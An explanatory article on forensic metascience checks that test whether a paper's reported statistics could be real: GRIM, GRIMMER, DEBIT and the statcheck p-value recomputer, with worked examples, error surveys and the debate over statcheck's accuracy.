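# Forensic consistency tests for reported statistics

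## What reported statistics reveal without the raw data

A forensic consistency test checks, without the raw data, whether the numbers in a research paper could have come from the study it describes. Most empirical papers report a few summary statistics (numbers that condense a sample, such as an average) instead of the measurements themselves. These statistics depend on one another, so a mistaken or invented one will often be inconsistent with the rest. The practice is now called forensic metascience, and Heathers (2025) has written a free textbook on it, whose intended readers include integrity officers and journalists.

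An invented study will do as an example. Forty people spend a week going to bed either at a fixed hour or whenever they like, and then rate their sleep in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The authors report this:

| Group | N | Mean | SD | t | df | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bedtime | 20 | 5.25 | 1.16 | 2.20 | 38 | .034 |
| Free bedtime | 20 | 4.40 | 1.27 | | | |

N is the number of people in a group, and the mean is the sum of their ratings divided by N. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. To compute it, one squares each rating's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by N − 1 and takes the square root.

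The other three columns compare the groups. The test statistic t is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference expected from chance alone. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread. Each group loses one because its mean is calculated from the same ratings. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the bedtimes made no difference to sleep. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

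### How the numbers constrain one another

The degrees of freedom follow from the two group sizes: 20 + 20 − 2 = 38. A reported value of 36 would imply that the analysis left out two of the people counted in the group descriptions.

N also restricts the possible means. The ratings are whole numbers, so their sum is too, and the mean of 20 ratings can only change in steps of 1/20, or 0.05. The smallest step by which a statistic can change is its granularity. A mean of 5.25 is possible because it corresponds to a total of 105. A mean of 5.27 is not, even allowing for rounding. The exact mean could be anything from 5.265 up to (but not including) 5.275, a range called the rounding interval. Multiplying by 20 gives a total between 105.3 and 105.5, and there is no whole number in that range. The GRIM test checks reported means with this calculation.

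When responses are whole numbers, their squares are too, so only certain SDs are possible for a given N and mean. The ends of the scale also limit how large the SD can be. With 20 people, a mean of 5.25 and a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible SD is 2.75, which would require nearly everyone to answer either 1 or 7.

The means, SDs and Ns together then fix t. For two groups of equal size:

t = (5.25 − 4.40) / √((1.16² + 1.27²) / 20) = 0.85 / 0.385 = 2.21

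The printed t of 2.20 is correct. It was computed from the unrounded SDs, whereas a reader has only the rounded ones. An SD printed as 1.16 lies between 1.155 and 1.165, and putting the extreme values of both SDs through the formula gives a t between 2.20 and 2.22. A checker who ignores these rounding intervals will wrongly flag errors in many sound papers.

Finally, t and the degrees of freedom determine p. A t of 2.20 with 38 degrees of freedom gives p = .034. The program statcheck automatically recomputes p-values from the text of articles. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) describe how it allows for rounding: if an article reports t = 2.5, the program accepts any p-value that fits a t between 2.45 and 2.54. If the sleep researchers had printed p = .043, the value would be inconsistent with their t, but the result would still be significant. If they had printed p = .34, the conclusion would change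 too. This is called a decision error, meaning that the reported and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

None of this establishes that forty people ever rated their sleep. The table above passes every check described so far, and it is fictitious.

### Impossible and implausible values

An impossible value is a reported number that no dataset of the stated kind and size could produce, such as a mean of 5.27 from 20 whole-number ratings. Because the reasoning is arithmetic, the conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold, and neither chance nor an unusual sample can explain the number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, states that a GRIM failure has no evidential value if the variable was continuous, such as weight or duration. The preprint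 therefore recommends conditional wording, in which the checker calls a mean inconsistent *if* the scores were whole numbers and N is correct.

An implausible value is one that some dataset could produce, but only with very low probability under the stated design. Jung, Hussey and Elson make the same distinction between impossible and implausible results in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*. Usually the pattern in a set of numbers is implausible, rather than any single number.

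SDs vary a good deal between small samples. An SD of 1.2 from 20 people has a standard error of about 0.19, so it would be strange, though arithmetically possible, for several groups' SDs to agree to within a hundredth or two. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn noticed unusually similar SDs in a paper by Sanna and colleagues, who had tested whether people behave more kindly when they stand somewhere high. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The group means ran from about 40 to 86 grams, yet the SDs were 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65. In *Just post it* (2012), Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing all three groups from populations with the same spread. This assumption favoured the authors, since the spreads of the real populations could only differ more. Even so, the SDs were as close together as the published ones in only 1.3% of the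 simulations.

This 1.3% is also the test's false positive rate, the share of sound papers it flags. Among a thousand honest experiments of this design, about thirteen would have SDs this close together, and a checker who treated that as proof would wrongly accuse the teams behind them. Simonsohn thought the result too weak to support a suspicion as serious as misconduct. He pooled the paper's three experiments and found that only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers matched the published one. He then looked for the same pattern in other papers by the same team and by other people. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but cannot eliminate it.

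The real false-alarm rate can also be much higher than the nominal one, because the probability comes from a model of how chance operates in the study, and that model may be wrong. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined the baseline tables of 5,087 randomised trials, which describe the patients in each group before treatment. If patients were allocated randomly, the groups should differ by about as much as chance predicts. He set a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which should flag about one sound trial at most in a collection of that size. It flagged 82 of the 5,015 trials that journals had not retracted.

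Some of those trials may be fraudulent, but Carlisle also lists unintentional error, correlation, stratified allocation and poor methodology as possible explanations. Of these, correlation and stratified allocation are failures of the model. Height and weight are correlated, so a group that happens to be taller will probably be heavier too, and a calculation that treats these as two separate coincidences exaggerates how odd the table is. In stratified allocation, researchers deliberately balance the groups, for instance by age, so the groups resemble each other more closely than they would by chance alone.

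### What a checker needs, and papers with nothing to test

| Question | Kind of test | What the paper has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does p match the test result? | Impossible values | Test statistic, degrees of freedom, p, and whether the test was one-tailed |
| Can this mean exist? | Impossible values | The N behind that mean, the number of decimals, the step of the scale, the number of items averaged |
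| Can this SD exist? | Impossible values | All of the above, plus the SD and preferably the formula |
| Are the groups too alike, or too different? | Implausible values | Means, SDs and Ns for several groups or variables, and the method of allocation |
| Do the digits look natural? | Implausible values | A large collection of numbers of the same type |

Many papers don't report the statistics these tests need. Theoretical and interview-based papers have no such statistics. Some papers show their results only as graphs, or give "p < .05" without a test statistic. Others report means of continuous measurements, which have no useful granularity. And once a sample reaches about 100, practically any mean with two decimals is possible, because the steps between possible means are as small as the rounding.

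An automated check can also miss reported numbers because of how a paper formats them. Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies) from the social sciences, and the program could read results in only 87. It detects results written in the running text in American Psychological Association style, such as "t(38) = 2.20, p = .034", and often misses those in tables. It would probably find nothing to check in the sleep study, although a person with a calculator can check nearly every number in it. A paper without flags may therefore not have been tested at all, and anyone who screens a large collection should count untested papers separately from those that passed.

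### Why a number fails

The most ordinary cause is a typing error, such as two swapped digits or a figure copied from the wrong row. When Tim van der Zee and two colleagues listed about 150 errors in four articles about diners at an Italian buffet, he told Mare, the newspaper of Leiden University, that most of them were "really not so bad on their own". Their number worried him. Labels can be wrong too. If the sleep researchers had printed standard errors in the SD column, it would show 0.26 and 0.28, and a checker who treated those values as SDs would compute a t of about 10.

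A wrong N is suspected nearly as often. Suppose one person in the fixed-bedtime group skipped the question and the other 19 ratings added up to 100. The mean would be 5.26, which is correct for 19 people but impossible for the 20 in the table. An undisclosed exclusion would produce the same mismatch, so the arithmetic cannot distinguish it from a skipped question. The authors may have excluded someone for a good reason, such as a failed attention check, or because the result looked better without that person.

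Software rounding and statistical corrections can also cause results to fail these tests. Some programs round a final 5 to the nearest even digit, so a mean of 5.125 (a total of 41 from eight people) appears as 5.12, not 5.13. A checker who assumes ordinary rounding will declare 5.12 impossible. Nuijten and Polanin also warn about corrections for multiple testing. An author who ran three tests may multiply each p-value by three and print p = .102 next to t(38) = 2.20. The correction is legitimate, but statcheck will flag the result because the printed p no longer matches the printed t. It will also flag results in which authors adjusted only the degrees of freedom.

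The checker can also make mistakes. Age often causes them, because some researchers record it in completed years and others calculate it from the date of birth. A missing zero can also mislead. With 16 participants, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researchers rounded to one decimal place, but impossible if they meant 3.40 and their software dropped the last digit. The way a score was built can matter even more. Wisman and Shrira had reported that men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal, and a commentary by Sakaluk found several of their means to be impossible, assuming that each man gave one whole-number rating. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which makes the granularity two or three times finer, and some of the impossible means became possible. Similarly, the impossible mean of 5.27 in the sleep study would be possible, as 316/60, if each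 person's score were the average of three questions.

Fabrication means reporting values that no measurement produced. Someone who invents means and SDs without a dataset is likely to pick a combination that cannot exist. If they instead invent the individual ratings and summarise them with software, the results will be consistent with each other, so tests for impossible values will not detect the fabrication, though tests for implausible values might. Simonsohn argues that inventing convincing data requires a good sense of how much results vary from sample to sample, and people tend to underestimate that variation, so their invented groups come out too similar. A failed test rarely shows which of these causes is responsible, and finding out usually requires the authors' explanation or the raw data.

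### Origins

The tests took their present form in anaesthesiology and psychology during the 2010s, largely among people who doubted particular papers but had no data to settle the question. In anaesthesiology, Carlisle's work on baseline tables from 2012 onwards led to the discovery that much of Yoshitaka Fujii's research was fraudulent, according to Retraction Watch (2017), a site that tracks withdrawn papers. In psychology, Simonsohn published his analysis of two researchers in 2012. Both had given him their raw data, which ruled out reporting errors and revealed further anomalies, and both resigned after their institutions investigated. When he asked others for data, the most common answer was that it no longer existed, and a third case, in which he was almost certain of fraud, stayed unresolved because he could not get the data. In *Statistical heartburn*, van der Zee, Anaya and Brown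 (2017) checked the means, SDs and test statistics in the buffet articles from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab against the sample sizes, while their attempts to obtain the data failed. Such checks are now becoming routine in medicine. Jung and colleagues report that Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of health research, will soon require its reviewers to apply a set of forensic checks called INSPECT-SR.

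## Recomputing p-values with statcheck

The p-value is the easiest reported number to check by computer, because authors usually print it in the same sentence as the test statistic and degrees of freedom that determine it. Statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, can check a whole article in seconds. It runs as a website or as a package for the statistical programming language R. In *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, Nuijten (2018) compares it to a word processor's spellchecker, which is useful even though it flags some correct words, such as her first name.

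### How the program reaches a verdict

Statcheck first converts the PDF or web page to plain text. This step loses some results because certain publishers print signs such as "<" and "=" as small images, which the converter cannot read. Web pages usually convert cleanly.

The program then searches the text for fixed patterns. It recognises t, F (which compares several means at once), r (a correlation), χ² (chi-square, often used for counts) and Z (which follows the normal curve). Later versions also read Q, a test common in meta-analyses. The result has to follow American Psychological Association (APA) style exactly. For example, the program skips "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02" because the MSE value comes between the F and the p.

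For each result, statcheck calculates p from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and compares it with the printed value. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .03. The recomputed p is .036. The printed t could have been rounded from any value between 2.195 and 2.205, so p could be anywhere from .0358 to .0366, which still rounds to .04. Statcheck therefore labels the result inconsistent. Because .03 and .036 are both below .05, it does not count as a decision error. The author may have cut p off after two decimals instead of rounding it.

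Now suppose the paper reports t(28) = 1.95, p < .05. The recomputed p is .061, or between .0606 and .0619 allowing for rounding of t. The result is reported as significant but is not, at least by the usual two-tailed test, so this is a decision error. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) call this a "gross inconsistency" in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*.

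The allowance for rounding makes errors harder to detect when results are reported with fewer decimals. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 would give p = .055, but the printed 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so the program accepts the result. It would also have accepted the 1.95 above if the authors had rounded it to 2.0.

Rounding the p-value can hide a doubtful claim too. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, gives the example "We found a significant difference, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p is .054, which correctly rounds to .05, so statcheck reports no error, though a human reader would probably object. By default the program also treats a printed "p = .05" as a claim of significance. Nuijten and colleagues looked at 236 such cases and found that the papers' authors had interpreted 94.3%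 of them as significant.

A one-tailed test only counts differences in the direction that the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the observed difference is in that direction. The t of 1.95 would then give p = .031, and "p < .05" would be correct. Statcheck can search the article for the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and it passes the result if any of them appears and the halved p-value would match. Nuijten and colleagues used this option in their survey, but the manual lists it as off by default.

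The option can make statcheck miss real errors, because a single mention of a "directional" hypothesis applies it to every test in the article. Even with the option on, statcheck will flag a correct one-tailed p-value if the difference went against the prediction. The correct value is then 1 − p/2, or .97 in this example.

A flag only means that the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value disagree. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 next to p < .001, statcheck reports a decision error, even though the p-value is right and the F is wrong.

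### How common the errors are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, published between 1985 and 2013. They used only web versions, to avoid the problems with PDFs. The program extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of the articles.

| | Inconsistent | Decision error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

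The second row is much higher than the first because each article contains many tests, with a median of 11. This makes the share of articles a poor measure of how careful a field is. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but its articles had an average of 23 readable p-values each. Only 9.0% of those p-values were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates among the eight journals. Seven earlier studies, some from medicine and psychiatry, had found between 4.3% and 14.3% of results inconsistent. The rates did not rise over the 29 years, and in several journals they fell.

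Most of the inconsistencies did not affect any conclusion. Researchers gain little by reporting a p of .38 as .37, and Nuijten and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the errors were accidental. The decision errors are more worrying because they were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). In these articles, 76.6% of results were reported as significant, but 74.4% were significant after recomputation.

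This could mean that some researchers round p-values down on purpose, or that they check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Errors could also be equally common in both directions, with journals preferring to publish significant results. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also does not distinguish a paper's main hypothesis from a minor check, so some of the non-significant results may have been the ones the researchers wanted.

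False flags could also distort the comparison. Corrections for multiple testing raise the printed p above the recomputed one, so they mostly produce false decision errors among results reported as non-significant, which would make the imbalance look smaller than it is. One-tailed tests not labeled as such have the opposite effect and might account for part of the imbalance.

### The dispute over accuracy

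The developers first compared statcheck with a hand check that Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar had done on 49 articles. The program read 67.5% of the 1,148 results. Most of the others had an effect size or a similar number in the middle, or were in a table. Statcheck also found more errors, in 7.2% of the results it read, while the human checkers found errors in 4.3% of all results. Eleven of its 56 flags were for results printed as "p = .000", which the human checkers had accepted but statcheck counts as wrong because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. Another eleven discrepancies came from corrections for multiple testing.

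In a later, more detailed study, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the developers put the program's accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings and assumptions. Nature's *'Spell-Checker for Statistics' Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* repeated the estimate, giving the accuracy as more than 95%.

Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at Kaiserslautern, recalculated the program's performance from the same study and came to a much less flattering conclusion. In a comment under Nuijten's article he gave the counts for the tests that statcheck had read. He then added the tests it had not read, assuming that 5% of those were inconsistent too. Laid out in full, his figures look like this:

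| | Truly inconsistent | Truly consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Read and passed | 5 | 632 | 637 |
| Not read (estimated) | 22 | 413 | 435 |
| Total | 56 | 1,064 | 1,120 |

All the competing percentages come out of this one table:

- The program read 685 of the 1,120 tests, or 61%.
- Of the tests it read, it classified 661 correctly, or 96.5%. This is the kind of figure the developers quote.
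- Of the 48 tests it flagged, 29 were really inconsistent, or 60.4%.
- It caught 29 of the 34 inconsistent tests it read, or 85.3%, but only 29 of an estimated 56 in total, or 51.8%.

Accuracy is high because nearly all reported tests are consistent, and each one a program leaves unflagged counts as correct. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 1,064 of the 1,120 tests, or 95.0%. (Schmidt gives 95.4%, which does not match his counts.) The accuracy figure is therefore correct but of little use to a screener, who needs the 60% before writing to an author about a flagged result and the 52% when judging whether a paper without flags is free of errors.

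Neither number is very secure. The 22 unread errors are an assumption, though a reasonable one, since Nuijten and colleagues found no sign that results outside APA style are wrong more or less often. The 60% rests on 48 flags from one set of articles, and it would rise in a literature with more errors. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) offers an independent comparison. Statcheck flagged 34 of 252 complete test results; 29 of those flags (85%) were right, and it missed no errors. Of the five wrong flags, three occurred because the program did not recognise a correction for multiple comparisons, and two because it misclassified the test. A higher share of correct flags was to be expected here, because about 11.5% of the results were inconsistent, more than twice the rate in Schmidt's table.

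In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt originally complained that statcheck falsely flags legitimately corrected p-values. The developers had thought this would rarely matter, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known correction. In their 2017 study, they conceded that corrections are more common than that, and Schmidt puts the difference at a factor of about 50. The developers still maintain that corrections do not explain the high error rates in psychology, and that many of the corrected results they examined contained real reporting inconsistencies. For instance, an author can report a corrected p-value with the uncorrected degrees of freedom, so readers cannot reproduce it.

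The argument became heated because people had posted thousands of statcheck reports, including some on Schmidt's own work, on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The German Psychological Society, DGP (2016), objected to publicly flagging papers before anyone had double-checked the output, and wanted mistaken reports removed at once. In *Statcheck response* (2016), the developers replied that they had described the program's shortcomings in their publications, that authors were free to answer on PubPeer, and that they could not forbid anyone to use the software. This is a fair defence of the program, but it does little to justify the postings if around four in ten flags are wrong.

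Ingmar Böschen's objections in *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024) are more technical. Böschen ran the program on 187 short strings, each containing an invented test result. Ten were in proper APA style, and statcheck handled all of them correctly. Another 156 put each upper- and lower-case letter in place of the test statistic, as in "A(12)=.3, p<.05", first alone, then followed by 2, then by "^2". Statcheck mistook most of these for chi-square tests and reported decision errors. The last 21 were variants that authors might plausibly write or mistype, and the program detected none of them. They included a semicolon instead of a comma, degrees of freedom in square brackets, and a comma in a large number, as in t(1,234).

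Five-sixths of the 187 strings name tests that no one publishes, such as "k(12)", so they do not amount to an error rate. The list includes a few realistic cases, chiefly R², a measure of how well a model fits, which statcheck can misread as χ². Böschen also wrote a competing program, get.stats, which he says detected all 187 results.

Böschen's point about typing errors is harder to dismiss. A misplaced character can stop statcheck from recognising a result, so the program can miss the results that most need checking. One of his examples has a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both of which are impossible, and statcheck reports neither. He concludes that nobody should use statcheck, even on a single manuscript. That seems too strong for psychology papers in APA style, where a flag takes a minute to check by hand. A sensible check starts with the methods section and the table notes,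 which should mention any correction or one-tailed test.

### Use by journals

Some journals and publishers now run statcheck before publication. PsychOpen, a European open-access publisher, has applied it to every accepted research article since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies.

In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts examined whether this works. They compared two journals that had adopted the program, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. Inconsistencies fell in the journals that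 used statcheck, and the decline was "considerably steeper" than in the control journals. The same was true of decision errors around .05. The researchers call this preliminary support.

The control journals make it unlikely that the decline merely reflects psychologists everywhere becoming more careful. But the journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, and those that did may have made other changes too. By 2015, for example, *Psychological Science* was already awarding badges to papers with public data, and authors who expect others to open their data may check their numbers more carefully. With two journals in each group, the study cannot separate the effect of statcheck from that of such policies.

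Another problem is that the researchers counted errors with the same program the journals had used to remove them. Errors in tables, or in formats that statcheck cannot read, would not appear in the figures before or after. Böschen suspects that many results pass the journals' check only because the program does not recognise them. A corrected result may also be wrong, since an author can make the numbers agree by changing whichever one is easiest to change, and may be more tempted to do so when they know which check to expect. A hand count of all the tests in a sample of articles from before and after the journals adopted statcheck would show how much of the improvement is real.

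### Extracting the results that statcheck misses

Recomputing a p-value is simple. When statcheck misses an error, it is usually because it failed to find the numbers it needed. The APAfactor in its output gives some indication of how often this happens. It is the proportion of detected p-values that belonged to a complete result in APA style. If an article scores 0.3, statcheck could not test about 70% of the p-values it detected, and it may have failed to detect others.

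Other developers have tried to write more flexible patterns. Extracting a full test result is harder than extracting a lone p-value because the program has to find more parts and put them together correctly. *Reducing a Set of Regular Expressions* (2022) cites an earlier pattern-matching system that extracted p-values with 90.2% accuracy when they stood alone, but only 79.0% when a test statistic came with them. Looser patterns can also pick up text that is not a test result.

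Tables are a larger gap in coverage. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that turns table cells into lines of text and passes them to Böschen's get.stats. The program can also check results reported without a test statistic. Regression tables, for instance, often give only an estimated effect, its standard error, and asterisks for the significance level. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives an approximate Z, and from that a p-value.

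If a table shows an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, Z is 2.5 and p is about .012. Two asterisks, which usually mean p < .01, would look like an error. But the unrounded numbers could be 0.504 and 0.1952, which give a p just under .01, so the asterisks may be right. In small samples, the normal curve also understates how often large values occur by chance. With 20 degrees of freedom, the correct p for a value of 2.5 is about .02. A flag from such a table is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch between a printed t and a printed p. The program can also guess the p-values of cells without asterisks, but its developers have switched this off by default because it is not accurate enough.

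Language models do not need fixed patterns, because they can recognise a test result however the author has written it. In a thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes built one script that uses a language model to do statcheck's job and another for the GRIM test. The statcheck script found and checked results well, and Pleunes judged it ready for practical use.

It is safest to use the model only to extract the numbers and to do the calculation with ordinary code. The model may still copy a number wrongly, or correct a typing error that the check was supposed to find, so a screener should search the paper for each extracted number before acting on a flag.

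The GRIM script did much worse and missed many of the means it should have tested. Papers usually report a t-value, its degrees of freedom and its p-value together, but a mean may appear in a table, the sample size in the methods section, and the rating scale elsewhere. The model often could not determine whether a mean came from whole-number data, which the GRIM test requires.

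## Checking means and standard deviations with GRIM and GRIMMER

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) takes one multiplication once a checker has the mean, the sample size and the type of scale. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced it in *The GRIM test* with an invented experiment in which students drink water with or without cherry Kool-Aid powder, then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The mean rating is 5.19 for the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers and 3.87 for the 27 water drinkers.

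### From a mean back to a total

Because the ratings are whole numbers, so is their sum S. A mean M printed with two decimals therefore passes GRIM if some whole number S satisfies

N × (M − 0.005) ≤ S < N × (M + 0.005)

For the Kool-Aid group, the limits are 28 × 5.185 = 145.18 and 28 × 5.195 = 145.46. No whole number lies between them, so the mean is impossible. The nearest totals, 145 and 146, give means that round to 5.18 and 5.21. The other group's mean is also impossible, because 104/27 rounds to 3.85 and 105/27 to 3.89. Both means fail whether the scale has five points or seven.

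Brown and Heathers imagine that the researcher had tampered with the results. In their scenario, the real means were 4.79 and 4.27, which did not differ significantly (p = .17). The researcher brought p below .001 by adding 0.40 to the first mean and subtracting 0.40 from the second. The example contains a mistake, because a mean of 4.27 is also impossible for 27 people: 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30.

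### The chance that a wrong mean passes

A mean with two decimals can end in any of 100 ways, from .00 to .99. If 28 people gave whole-number ratings, only 28 of those endings can occur, one for each possible remainder when the total is divided by 28. A mean with random decimals has a 28% chance of passing GRIM. In general the chance is about N/100, so a wrong mean from 10 people will probably fail, while one from 90 people will probably pass. At N = 100 every ending is possible, so the test has no power.

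GRIM is more likely to detect an error when several means are wrong. Brown and Heathers give the example of six mistyped means, each from 75 people. Each mean has a 75% chance of passing the test, but the chance that all six pass is 18%.

GRIM can also check larger samples when more decimals are reported, up to 1,000 with three decimals. A percentage with one decimal counts as a three-decimal number, because 29.1% is 0.291. If a paper reports that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement, the number who agreed would have to lie between 246.1 and 246.9, which is impossible because that range contains no whole number. The same check applies to the accuracy scores of machine-learning systems.

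Many psychological measures average several questions. If each person's score is the average of k whole-number answers, it changes in steps of 1/k, and the checker has to replace N with kN. Suppose 21 people answer three questions each, and the reported mean of their scores is 3.77. The denominator is 63, so the answers would have to add up to between 237.2 and 237.8. No whole number lies in that range, so the mean fails. With 25 people and five questions, the denominator is 125, and every mean reported to two decimals passes. If the researchers added up the answers instead of averaging them, each score is a whole number and the denominator is still N.

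### Extending the test to standard deviations

Anaya (2016) showed in *The GRIMMER test* that SDs of whole-number data are granular too. He had a computer list the possible variances (squared SDs) for each sample size and noticed that their decimals follow repeating patterns. Aurélien Allard later replaced the lists with algebra.

Let Q be the sum of the squared scores. The definition of the SD can be rearranged to give

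Q = (N − 1) × SD² + S²/N

Q has to be a whole number because it is a sum of squared whole numbers. It must also be odd if S is odd and even if S is even. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so both sums are odd when the number of odd scores is odd, and even otherwise.

Take 10 people with a mean of 3.50. Their total S is 35, so S²/N is 122.5. The printed SD, like the mean, stands for a range of exact values, which gives a range for Q:

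| Printed SD | Range of Q | Whole number in range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 135.35 to 135.57 | None | Impossible |
| 1.22 | 135.79 to 136.01 | 136 (even) | Impossible, because S is odd |
| 1.27 | 136.90 to 137.13 | 137 (odd) | Possible |

The ratings 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 have a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.27. For ten whole-number ratings with this mean, the only possible SDs between 1.00 and 1.40 are 1.08, 1.18, 1.27 and 1.35.

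The test loses power as the SD and N increase. Rounding the SD to two decimals makes the range of Q about 0.02 × SD × (N − 1) wide, and acceptable values of Q are 2 apart, so a random SD passes with a probability of about SD × (N − 1)/100. For an SD of 2, this probability reaches 100% at N = 51.

Anaya's simulations also show that GRIMMER is most useful when people give similar answers. They include only means that had already passed GRIM, so GRIM would have missed every failure. With 51 or more people, no SD above 2 failed. But among SDs below 1, 56% of the combinations still failed at N = 99, where GRIM alone detects only 1% of random means.

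GRIMMER does not check whether the scores fit on the scale. Five positive whole numbers cannot have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 100.8, but Anaya notes that GRIMMER accepts this combination for five people because it allows negative scores.

GRIMMER needs more care than GRIM when each person's score is the average of k answers. The SD describes N people, not kN answers, so replacing N with kN gives the wrong result. The checker should instead leave N unchanged and multiply the mean, the SD and their rounding limits by k, which turns each person's score back into a whole-number total. The function documented in *GRIMMER_test* includes Allard's extension for scales with several questions.

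Software for these tests can also be wrong. Scrutiny is a free R package that uses Allard's method, and an edition of its user guide, scrutiny's *GRIMMER*, advises against using the setting for multiple questions because of a bug. The guide's sample output also marks a mean of 3.6 with an SD of 3.11 as impossible for 25 people. But seven 0s, one 2, eight 3s, two 4s and seven 8s have a mean of exactly 3.6 and an SD that rounds to 3.11. Later releases may have corrected this, but the error is a good reason to confirm a GRIMMER flag by hand.

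### Yes/no answers

Researchers often code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and report the mean and SD of the result. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, Q equals S, and the mean completely determines the SD:

SD = √(M × (1 − M) × N/(N − 1))

Heathers and Brown turned this formula into a test called DEBIT, the descriptive binary test. In an example from scrutiny's *DEBIT*, 20 people have a reported mean of 0.35 and an SD of 0.18. The formula gives an SD of 0.49, so the reported one is impossible. For large samples N/(N − 1) is practically 1, so DEBIT works as well for 2,000 people as for 20. It can seldom be used, though, because most papers report yes/no answers as percentages without an SD.

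### Impossible means in psychology journals

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals, chosen because they contained the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale. They discarded 189, mostly because the samples were too large or the data unsuitable. Of the remaining 71, 36 (51%) had at least one apparently impossible mean or percentage. Fifteen of the 36 had only one or two, probably typing errors with little effect on the conclusions. Five had a few that might affect the main results, and 16 had a larger number, often in several places.

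The 51% applies only to articles with groups small enough to test, and it is weak evidence about psychology as a whole. Like the share of articles with a statcheck error, it also depends on how many numbers each article reports.

To find out whether the flags were right, Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. Eight authors sent data, although one set was incomplete, and a ninth confirmed the problem without sending any. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error.

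A wrong N or missing answers explained at least some of the problems in six of the nine papers. One paper gave the wrong number of participants in its methods section. Another underreported the exclusions from one group by five. A third counted several participants in the sample who had been dropped from the analysis. The means in these papers could be correct even though they were impossible for the stated N.

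Other errors were more serious. One team selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, which counted the mean and SD of one group as two more participants in the other. Another article had so many mistakes in its analysis that Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting it. They also misread one article by treating the average of several questions as a single rating, though that article turned out to have other errors.

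None of the nine explanations involved fabrication, but this is weak evidence about how often impossible means are invented. The other 12 datasets never arrived, and someone who had invented the numbers would have had no data to send. Five authors refused to share, two did not answer, one could not be reached, and four had agreed but sent nothing usable. The check also left out the 15 articles with minor problems, so the share of those that were flagged correctly is unknown.

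When the data aren't available, the reported t can help identify a typing error. Brown and Heathers describe two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and a t of 2.31. If the author mistypes the first mean as 5.63, it fails GRIM and gives a t of 3.36 instead of 2.31. The mismatch suggests that the software calculated t from the correct mean and the error came later.

If the t statistic fits an impossible mean exactly, Brown and Heathers suspect that someone may have calculated it from invented numbers. But their nine cases show that a wrong N is a common cause of impossible means, and an N that is off by one barely changes t. The checker should first see whether the degrees of freedom imply a different N.

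### Assumptions that cause false alarms

**Whole-number data.** Ages, durations, and scores that the researchers transformed or weighted may have decimals. Sometimes a checker has to guess whether the data were whole numbers. Brown and Heathers thought that people offering up to five dollars in an economic game might well choose $1.50. They were more confident about an experiment in which people estimated their distance from a live tarantula in inches, since hardly anyone would answer with a fraction of an inch.

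GRIM needs the size of each group, but some papers give only the total sample size. In an example from scrutiny's *GRIM*, a study of 40 people reported group means of 5.3 and 4.71. A mean of 4.71 is impossible with 20 people in each group, but Patricia Bauer and Gregory Francis found that both means are possible if the group with the mean of 4.71 had 17 people and the other had 23. Scrutiny's *GRIM* shows that the group with the lower mean could also have been the larger one, with 21 people to the other's 19.

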